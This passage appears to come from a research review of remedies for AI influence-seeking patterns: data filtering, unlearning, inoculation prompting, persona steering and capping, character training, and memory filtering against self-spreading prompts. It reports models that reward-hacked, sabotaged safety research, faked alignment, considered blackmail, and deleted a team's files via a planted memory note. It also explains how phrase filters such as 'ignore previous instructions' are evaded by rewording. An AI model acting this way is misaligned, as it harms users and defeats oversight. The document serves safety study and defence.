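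Keeping the material out of pretraining is more direct. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after discarding documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards.

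O'Brien and colleagues say 10,000 training steps isn't a lot in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run many thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good data. The benchmark they used, together with its training texts, cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering forces a developer to make one choice for all users, including virologists. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the company AE Studio, describes a method called GRAM that avoids this. Anthropic published the paper on its alignment blog in July 2026. GRAM adds a small module to the network for each sensitive field. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore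 ends up in the module, which the developer can switch off for users who don't need that knowledge.

Roland and colleagues scored a model's remaining knowledge as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the same text equally well. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep. On one topic it was meant to lose, it scored 0.61, close to the 0.65 of a model trained on filtered data. The scores on the removed topic are well above zero, probably because predicting any story mostly requires knowing English. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every model size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and larger models fell further behind ordinarily trained ones on the removed subjects.

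GRAM's most useful property may be that it tolerates bad labels. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, models scored 0.60 on the forgotten fields with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Filtering misses unlabelled virology papers, so the model learns from them as usual, whereas with GRAM much of what the model learns from them seems to collect in the virology module anyway.

The relearning test was much gentler than O'Brien and colleagues' test. It used about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million, so GRAM's removal could be shallower than these figures suggest. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

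### Why success with knowledge may not carry over

All these removal experiments concern knowledge or skills, but an influence-seeking pattern is mainly a disposition. A model doesn't need rare facts to flatter a user or save a note for its next session.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the distinction between facts and tendencies matters a great deal. Facts about viruses are precise and come from a small share of the documents, so a filter can catch most of them. A tendency to be abusive, or to go along with harmful requests, can come from almost any text. They point to two other groups that filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining and got models that were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models, filtering did not consistently help against fine-tuning attacks. The two kinds of filtering do produce different results,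 and one speculative explanation is that a model needs examples of bad behaviour in training to learn to avoid it.

A forget set is also harder to write for a disposition than for a body of knowledge. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) points out that a deceptive model's knowledge is correct and only its report is wrong. The developer wants to keep that knowledge, along with the model's ability to follow instructions and play roles, and remove only their use in deception. A developer removing virology knowledge avoids this problem if they are willing to lose all of it.

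There is direct evidence that training can fail to remove a disposition. Dubiński and colleagues recount how, in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that behaved maliciously only when a trigger appeared. The behaviour could persist through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against deliberate attempts to provoke it. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises on its own.

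Distillation after unlearning might work better for dispositions, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it on them. One reason for doubt is that student models can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits.

### Misalignment that grew out of reward hacking

The best evidence on a disposition that researchers did not plant comes from a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which Dubiński and colleagues discuss at length. The team let models learn reward hacking on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before the tests run. The models went on to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their trainers' aims. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training has broad effects.

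The team then applied ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. Misbehaviour disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some measures in agentic tests, where a model works through a task by taking actions. Testing the model only in chat would have missed this. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, safety training on a more diverse set of situations worked, which suggests that the chat-based training failed mainly because it covered too narrow a range of situations.

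Preventing the cheating also worked, but developers can't always find every loophole. Inoculation prompting leaves the loophole open and permits the hack during training. The models still learned to hack, but their wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, so learning to cheat leads to other bad behavior. In their view, permitting the hack breaks that association. Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

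In some settings, inoculation can also prevent the undesired behaviour itself. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code that passed only the given tests, using prompts that asked for such code. The models then showed less of that behaviour, without substantially losing the desired skills. The prompts that drew out the behaviour most strongly before training worked best.

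Attempts to replicate Anthropic's result have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute used openly available models, which learned to hack reliably but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests. Inoculation brought no measurable benefit. This is probably weak evidence against the technique. In the discussion below their post, Golechha and colleagues agreed that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made those results hard to interpret.

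Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that rewarded cheating. They scored the models on ten measures, including whether a model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague. Models that learned to hack without inoculation became more misaligned. Inoculated models also hacked, but scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

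They mainly wanted to know whether developers could inoculate a model in advance, so that it would also withstand training by somebody else. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way of finding flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than if it had never been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 without them. The same technique did create a new link, between hacking and a style of moral reasoning, so breaking an old association may be much harder than adding one. The dataset may also have been too small, since 200 million tokens is tiny next to pretraining.

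A model inoculated with an ordinary prompt can still misbehave when given that prompt again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that described the model as doing so. The trained model behaved well on unrelated questions without the prompt. With the prompt, 11.6% of its answers to those questions were misaligned when it had been trained on its own outputs, and 21.6% when it had been trained on another model's. In a different experiment, even prompts that forbade the unwanted behaviour could trigger it, because they shared a few words with the inoculation prompt.

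Training on the model's own outputs usually reduced the effect, and so did including its written reasoning, which cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1% in one model. Anthropic's training included both. But Anthropic tested without the inoculation prompt, so the 75–90% figure doesn't measure what happens when a similar prompt appears in use.

### Copying weights and evolving

A remedy that works on today's weights could fail later if the pattern adapts. Adaptation requires variation as well as copying, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) separates the two by comparing five ways a language model could reproduce.

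| How the model reproduces | Where variation comes from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody, or the model itself, copies the weight file | Nowhere | Exact copies, which cannot evolve |
| The model writes out a program that trains a new model from scratch | Mistakes in writing out the program | Very small models evolved |
| A program copies the weights and changes some at random | The random changes | Populations died out, stopped changing, or improved a little and stalled |
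| The model teaches a new model through its own outputs | Mistakes in sampling | The program passed on almost exactly, the knowledge only in part |
| Somebody copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy on an inherited, changing set of texts | Changes to the texts | Not tested |

In the experiment in the second row, Hintze started 100 tiny models, of about 27,000 weights each, from an ancestor that copied itself correctly only 5.5% of the time. Each model had a fixed amount of computation, so those that used less of it per copy and copied more accurately left more working offspring. After 16 generations, the survivors copied themselves correctly 92% of the time. They had inherited two lucky mutations, one of which raised the rate at which the models learned.

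In the third row, twelve populations stopped mutating altogether, all by commenting out the line of code that altered the weights. Mutations usually broke the program, so a model that never mutated left more working offspring. Selection for reliable copying can therefore end evolution, and a language model can reach a mutation rate of exactly zero, which Hintze says no organism can.

Hintze tried the fourth method on a real model, Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained models available. Training a child on 2 billion tokens of its parent's output took about two days on a rented high-end chip, and the child recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on benchmarks. Training a population of 100 better-trained children would have taken about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. That makes evolution by teaching implausible for a hobbyist or an escaped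 model, but it is weaker evidence about large companies, which distil models routinely.

Exact copying is the easier case for a developer. If thousands of servers run the same weights, a fix that works on one copy works on all of them, and none of the copies can adapt in the meantime. Adaptation requires somebody to vary the weights, which at present mostly means people fine-tuning them and keeping the versions they like. This resembles the one method that Hintze left untested, and I expect that method to matter most for patterns in weights because it needs few resources and keeps nearly everything the parent model learned.

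### Copies held by others and text that restores the pattern

Retraining works best when every copy of the pattern is in weights that one developer controls, and the developer thinks to train on the situations where the behaviour appears. The developer also has to fix any faulty reward behind the pattern, or the next round of training may produce it again.

Retraining produces a new file and leaves every earlier file unchanged, including any copies that outsiders have downloaded or stolen. In the invented two-level example from the previous section, the pattern died out only if developers blocked more than 62% of new sets of weights. A company that removed the pattern from all of its own models would not stop it if those models accounted for only half of the new carriers.

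Text can also bring a pattern back without any change to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had little knowledge of dangerous biology, but they answered questions about it well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. Dispositions can probably return in a similar way. A model that no longer tends to write self-promoting notes may still follow one it finds in its memory that tells it to copy the note into another agent's file.

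Even if developers train the model to ignore such notes, the notes remain and can influence the next model that reads them and hasn't had the same training.

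## Steering and anchoring as remedies for personas

Developers who retrain a model often don't know why it behaves badly. It may be playing a character who would behave that way. If so, they could change the character or hold the model to a better one. Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. Persona anchoring covers any training or steering that keeps a model in its intended character. Both have improved models' answers in experiments, but the experimenters didn't count copies of a persona, so any effect on its spread is an inference.

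### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out the theory behind many of these remedies and credit it to earlier writers. Predicting the next words of a novel or a forum thread requires some representation of what the people in it want and believe, so pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, human and machine. Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn the model into a product, selects one of these characters, the helpful Assistant, and refines its traits. Users then mostly interact with the Assistant.

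The theory predicts that rewarding the answer y to the prompt x will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer x with y. In one experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. People who used those names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, and the training had apparently made the Assistant more like someone from that time. The same principle would also explain why inoculation prompting can work.

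Assistants also do things their developers had no reason to train into them. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. They think the model was drawing on AI characters in its training text.

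Developers could therefore give models better characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of well-behaved AI to pretraining data and got better-behaved assistants. Descriptions of badly behaved AI had the opposite effect.

One weakness of the theory is that it is hard to refute. When an assistant makes a mistake that no person would, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying model is simulating the character poorly. They may be right, but the same explanation could account for a lot of evidence against the theory.

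### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Much of the support for persona selection comes from emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. The educational result fits the persona account well, because a teacher can show students insecure code without being malicious.

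In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect with bad advice as well as bad code. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect. A reward score contains very little information about what an evil character is like, so the model had probably learned one before this training.

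To find that character, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. From 2.1 million features, they shortlisted 1,000 whose activity had risen after the bad training. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour of the badly trained models. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm.

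It took very little training to reverse most of the misalignment that GPT-4o had learned from insecure code. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, cut them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after this fine-tuning.

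The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the wider misalignment without undoing its cause. If so, later fine-tuning might bring the bad character back, as it can after shallow unlearning. Monitoring the toxic feature could give some warning, because the feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while tests of behaviour still found nothing wrong.

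In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the steering in four openly released models. Adding a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction returned them almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same material did.

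When influence-seeking patterns spread from prompts into weights, chat logs are probably more dangerous than manifestos written in a villain's voice. A manifesto may do little when it turns up in fine-tuning data because, unlike a chat log, it doesn't show the model how the Assistant answers.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a rival account, in which harmful fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep its characters apart, as well as moving the Assistant towards a villain. One proposed test is to repeat the harmful training while forcing the model to keep answering questionnaires in character as various other personas. If the Assistant still turned bad, the collapse would not be necessary for misalignment. If the collapse were necessary, steering away from the villain would repair only part of the damage.

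### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant itself. They used three models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They located the Assistant by comparing it with 275 character archetypes, including editor, jester, ghost and leviathan:

1. For each archetype, they gave the model five different instructions to play that character and asked it 240 questions under each, which produced 1,200 answers.
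2. Another AI model judged whether each answer was in character, and they discarded the failures.
3. They averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers to get a vector (a list of numbers) for each role.
4. They did the same for answers the model gave as its normal self.

The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the normal Assistant minus the average of the role vectors for roles the model fully took on. The further a model's activations lie along this direction, the more it behaves as the Assistant.

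As a check, they computed the direction along which the roles differ most. It pointed much the same way. The roles lined up along it similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

The axis seems to predate post-training, as persona selection would predict. When Lu and colleagues steered base models along it, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. Steering the post-trained models in the opposite direction made them invent human names and birthplaces. Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose.

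This direction is probably not the only internal control on the persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only for measurement, and reports that individual features which separate the Assistant from storytelling also move a model between the Assistant and other roles.

To see when models leave the Assistant persona, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with coding and writing kept the tested models close to the Assistant. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away, especially when users disclosed something painful or pressed the model to describe its inner experience.

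In a statistical model, the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. The language model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of insider information, but a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the Assistant. At least in these models, a persona seems to last about as long as the text keeps prompting it.

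Drift along the axis made harmful answers more likely but did not guarantee them. Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues' remedy is activation capping, which steers the model only when it strays too far. At each chosen layer, they replace the activations h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the model's position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the model back to 5. Despite its name, the cap works as a floor. They set it at the 25th percentile of positions in their data, which was roughly the Assistant's own average, and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's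 80.

The researchers tested capping against persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests by having it play somebody who would. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3–88.5% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in the two models they tried it on, though Anthropic's own summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. It did not reduce overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

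Even a 60% cut would leave more than a quarter of the jailbreaks working. Lu and colleagues also used these tests to pick the best of many settings, so the effect might be smaller on new tests. They did not try capping on the largest models or on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

The case closest to a spreading persona was a simulated user who became convinced they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Without capping, Qwen called the user a pioneer and dismissed their family's worries. With capping, it was more measured and nudged them towards healthier behaviour. But Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages both times, so the comparison can't show what the user would have done next. A user who got the measured answers might have lost interest and never passed the prompt on, which is what would matter for transmission.

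Larger models drift too, though not always in ways that the axis captures. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models by giving them the record of a long coding session and then asking unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. An AI judge scored how assistant-like the answers were, from 0 to 3. Seventeen models scored at least 0.30 lower after the coding session than after meaningless filler of the same length. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5's score dropped by 1.20 and GPT-6's hardly dropped at all.

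Naming a favourite language is a fairly harmless change of manner, so it need not conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models in character. Steering along the one axis that Ding and colleagues tried did not restore the score. A short reminder in the conversation, telling the model that it was an AI without preferences, restored it almost completely in nearly every model. On other formatting tasks, however, a placebo reminder that didn't mention the persona helped just as much, so the reminder probably makes models follow instructions more closely in general.

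### Training a character into the weights

Developers can use character training instead of steering. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a humorous one, a loving one and a saboteur. A teacher model read the statements and answered questions in character. They then trained a smaller student model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Next, the student wrote descriptions of itself and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on 12,000 of these texts.

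They compared character training with two alternatives, describing the character in the prompt and steering the activations. To test how deep the character went, they told each model to drop any role-play and answer as its true self. The prompted models often went back to being a generic assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and character training was the most robust on average. Steering sometimes exaggerated the character into nonsense, and an AI judge found the trained models' answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78–94% of comparisons, depending on the model.

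All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones. It also doesn't show that training beats capping, because the steering in this comparison did not switch off when the model was already in character.

The two remedies also reach different copies of a model. Whoever runs a copy has to apply the cap, and someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. A trained character is stored in the weights, so every copy has it unless further training removes it.

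*Objective Matters* (2026) reports that researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on mathematics problems and measured dark personality traits such as narcissism. Ordinary fine-tuning shifted the traits slightly, and inoculation prompting did no better. Adding a penalty for straying from the original model's outputs left almost no measurable drift. A company that sells fine-tuning could add such a penalty to every customer's job, although the shifts it prevented in this test were small.

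Anchoring holds a model to whatever character it has, good or bad. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that repeating the full persona description at intervals reduced drift in AI systems that simulate people over long conversations. It also notes that a method that keeps a persona stable will preserve one that was inaccurate from the start. The saboteur that Maiya and colleagues trained is a more worrying example, because they used the same method to train the loving character.

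### Whether the persona or the text is what spreads

Adele Lopez, who documented the Spiral personas of 2025, treats the persona as the agent, with its own interest in continuing. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas treats the persona as a symptom and compares the underlying pattern, or meme, to a virus, which cannot move or act by itself. A user under a persona's influence is clearly not the parasite, and Douglas thinks the model playing the persona isn't either.

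Lopez and Douglas disagree less than they seem to, because a persona can have goals and pursue them without being the thing that gets copied. In Hull's terms, Lopez describes an interactor and Douglas describes a replicator.

The dispute would matter more if a persona could spread by some means other than text or weights. A user who recreates a persona from memory still has to type something. Steering vectors are an exception. An engineer could save the toxic persona's direction as a small file and add it to another running copy of the same model, without any bad text and without changing the stored weights. But this requires access to the model's activations and probably works only in closely related models.

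A persona can also appear in a new model without having spread from another one. If pretraining has already taught the model thousands of characters, a prompt only has to pick one out. Llama and Gemma produced mystical prose under extreme steering, which suggests that models may already contain something like the Spiral style. Douglas similarly compares the meme to prions, misfolded proteins that can arise spontaneously as well as spread. Similar personas in two models are therefore weak evidence that one came from the other.

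Apart from saved vectors, then, the copies appear to be in text and weights. Maiya and colleagues' results show how well training on text can instill a character in a model's weights. Their three student models' initial rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After each model had trained on the loving character, the correlation was 0.87.

If Lopez is right, steering a model away from a persona stops that persona from recruiting users through that model. A persona capable of planning might then try to move to a model whose operator doesn't steer it. If Douglas is right, steering treats a symptom and doesn't remove the text that spreads. Steering could still slow the spread if users share a prompt because they are attached to the character it produces.

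Douglas expects that training models to deny more firmly that they have a persona would mostly fail and might backfire. Making models less ready to adopt personas that users define is more promising. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers are less sensitive to persona prompts than fine-tuned or distilled ones. They also become worse at playing characters when users want them to. The tests measured how much a persona changed task performance, so it isn't clear that the same training would protect a model against personas like the Spiral ones.

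### A persona that helped to copy itself

In the persona self-replication experiment of 2026, a persona had better tools for copying itself than the Spiral personas had. The experimenters took an "awakened" persona from Reddit and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations until its weights favoured the persona. The persona then discussed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 what a successor should keep. Claude turned the discussion into a specification of topics, vocabulary and types of user, then used it to play the user in 50 new conversations. The experimenters fine-tuned ordinary GPT-4o on only those 50 conversations.

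To check whether the new weights favoured the persona, they removed its prompt and had the model rate seven descriptions of what it might be, from −2 to +2. They then subtracted the average rating of the other six descriptions from the persona's rating. The result was −1.08 for ordinary GPT-4o, +0.88 for the parent and +1.38 for the offspring. The increase from parent to offspring looks more like amplification than faithful copying. Training Llama-3.3-70B on the same conversations had a much weaker effect, raising its score from +0.25 to +0.42. Each figure comes from only four trials.

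In a second test, the original persona saw two answers to each of 50 questions, one from itself and one from another model, and had to pick its own. The table gives the percentage it got right; guessing would give about 50%. The original always had the persona's prompt, and the columns show whether the other model had it too.

| Other model | With the persona's prompt | Without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
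| Same weights as the original | 52% | 96% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 22% | 100% |
| Offspring GPT-4o | 58% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 52% | Not reported |

The prompt made far more difference than the weights. Without it, the original recognised its offspring as an impostor 98% of the time, so the fine-tuned weights did not produce a convincing copy by themselves. With the prompt, the rate was 58%, close enough to chance that the original may have been guessing. But with only 50 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 72%.

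The 22% is the most awkward result. The original persona could tell its own answers apart from those of an unmodified GPT-4o with the right prompt, but it took GPT-4o's for the genuine ones 78% of the time. The judging instructions also mattered a great deal, and the experimenters had rewritten them after an earlier version led the judge to favour exaggerated copies.

The experiment shows that fine-tuning on 50 conversations can move a preference for a persona from prompts into weights. This persona had help from a more capable model, access to fine-tuning and people running the process, so the result doesn't show that a persona could do this unaided. Whatever character OpenAI had trained into GPT-4o did not prevent the change, so anchoring probably needs to be combined with limits on who can fine-tune a model and how.

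### What may lie behind the persona

Persona-level remedies depend on the persona governing what the model does, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how far it does. In the "masked shoggoth" view, at one extreme, the underlying model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. In the "operating system" view, at the other extreme, the underlying model has no goals and merely runs the characters, so any goals belong to the characters.

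If the shoggoth view is right, training and steering improve only the mask. They would fail when the underlying model had a reason to drop it, most likely in a situation unlike any in training. Capping would help only if dropping the mask moved the model along the Assistant Axis, because a shoggoth that was still playing the Assistant well would already be above the floor, and capping would not change its behavior.

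On the operating system view, a persona-level remedy can work in principle but could fail in more ordinary ways. A developer might improve the Assistant, but a jailbreak could elicit a different persona. The Assistant might also have acquired a bad trait, which anchoring would preserve.

Marks and colleagues also describe a case in between, which they call a router. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking. The model might learn a simple mechanism that tries out characters until it finds one the user responds to. None of the characters would want to keep the user talking, so an investigator could question each one and find nothing wrong. The influence-seeking pattern would be in the weights, so the company would have to change what it rewards and retrain the model.

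The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file and continued the file. A model with steady goals of its own would presumably show them even without that formatting, so this behavior counts against the strongest shoggoth view.

In another test, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decided between a harmless task and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. They stopped just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's text. It wrote the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the poisoning 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. That could mean the underlying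 model shares those preferences, or only that the Assistant character's traits carry over into everything the model writes.

The answer could also change as developers do more post-training. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without drawing on any characters, as it did in programs that mastered chess and Go without seeing human games. Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training could give language models goals that belong to no persona, though they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

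## Input filtering and memory hygiene as remedies for prompts

Text can spread a pattern without any change to a model's weights or trained persona, so remedies for prompts act on the text. They keep it out of the model's input, stop it from working as an instruction, or limit where an agent can put it. Researchers have tested these remedies more directly than remedies for personas, and some experiments followed a text from one agent to the next. But the experimenters produced nearly all of the harmful texts on purpose, so the results provide little evidence of how often such texts would arise on their own.

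### How text leads to more copies of itself

People can spread a text by sharing it, as users did with the Spiral prompts. Agents can also spread text when one sends a message or leaves a file and another reads it and writes something similar. Many agents also have long-term memory, in which software saves their notes and loads them into later sessions.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested whether a text could keep spreading between agents. They let an agent that carried the text talk to one that didn't, wiped both conversations, and then paired the newly affected agent with a fresh one. The text survived only if agents saved it to a file and brought it up again in the next conversation. After many rounds of revision, they had texts that lasted through ten or more meetings. Harmful texts spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass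 any of them on, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Researchers found no clear case of prompts spreading from one AI agent to another outside the laboratory. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, several posts included requests to pass them on, but a handful of automated accounts had written most of the apparent copies. When those accounts stopped posting, the activity mostly died down.

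*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on agent memory. In the first session, an agent's instructions gave it a bad goal, but it lacked a tool or permission it needed. A second agent then started an unrelated task with ordinary instructions, the missing tool or permission, and the first agent's notes. In one scenario, the first agent regarded a team's wiki folder as a security risk but could only read files, so it left a note saying that the folder should be deleted. The second agent, whose task was to save some code changes, read the note and deleted the team's only copy of its operating guides.

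Across 20 scenarios and ten models, the second agent carried out the first one's goal in 58% of runs. It did so in 18% of runs when the instructions described only what the first agent cared about, and didn't tell it to pursue a goal or pass one on. It never did so when both sessions used ordinary instructions. An automated search had picked the instructions that worked best, so these rates don't predict what would happen in everyday use.

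### Filters on what goes in and out

The simplest filter looks for fixed phrases. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tried one that blocked any message matching one of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions". Rewording defeats such a filter because it changes the characters the filter matches while keeping the meaning. Agents reword things even when they aren't trying to evade a filter. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, a text promoting American dominance had turned into a note about the technical setup of the agents' computers some meetings later. Texts could spread just as well after their content had changed. A phrase filter also gives paraphrases an advantage, since it removes exact copies and leaves the rest.

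A language model can instead judge what a note means. Das and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read each note before the software saved it and reject any that looked hostile. In the runs they used to compare defences, this cut the share in which the bad goal got through from 71% to 34%. Over the full set of runs, the check cut that share from 48% to 14% for clearly harmful goals, such as an agent copying its own weights to an outside server, but only from 68% to 40% for less obvious ones.

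The auditor saw only the note, and "this folder is unsafe and should be deleted" is good advice about some folders. *MemPoison* (2026) adds that a filter has to judge each entry when the agent writes it, without knowing which other entries the agent will later combine it with. Filters that check one message at a time have a similar limitation in teams of agents. *PropGuard* (2026) reports that they catch some harmful content but can miss its source and which agents it has already affected.

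Some damaging text contains no instructions. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes adding plainly worded false statements to an agent's memory. The statements made up 1.2% of the entries and removed two-thirds of the memory's value, and the content filter did not flag them.

*SMSR* (2026) proves a general limit on filters of this kind. If a filter applies a fixed rule to the content of each memory when the agent retrieves it, an attacker with unlimited resources can always write an entry that passes the filter and still misleads the model, provided that fluent text exists close enough to any query for the search to find it. Such a filter could still work well most of the time, but it can't guarantee protection. *SMSR* concludes that a guarantee requires the software to record each memory's origin when the memory is written.

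Recording where memories came from doesn't help much unless the system acts strictly on that information. In *Utility Under Attack*, ranking memories from less trusted sources lower was no better than having no defence. The wiki note is a harder case because it came from the operator's own agent, which most systems would trust.

Filters can be cheap. Bhowmik ran four defences on ordinary conversations that contained no attacks, to see what they cost in everyday use:

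| Defence | What it blocked | Extra text processed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-phrase filter | Nothing | 0% |
| Check on whether a message came from the user | Nothing, since every message did | 0% |
| Model that screens messages before storage | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
| Model that screens memories on retrieval | 2.2% of memories judged | 3.0% |

None of them measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. The retrieval screen still made many mistakes. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and a reviewer found good reason for only 2 of 50 sampled removals. Other filters have reduced performance far more. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, a standard test of how agents handle instructions planted in the material they read, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks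 from 69.0% to 41.5%.

An operator can also warn the agent itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave agents a short instruction paragraph that described self-spreading texts and asked them not to pass such texts on. Texts that asked for a specific action stopped spreading. The researchers tried more than 150 new texts against warned copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, and none got past the first agent it reached. Some warned agents even persuaded the agent carrying the text to delete it.

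*AgentWorm* (2026) reports less encouraging results from tests of security instructions that real users had written for their agents. It concludes that the instructions help but are not reliable by themselves. They were more general than the warning in *Mind Viruses*, which may explain part of the difference. They are also stored in files that an attack can rewrite and that an agent treats as its own settings.

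### Keeping data from acting as instructions

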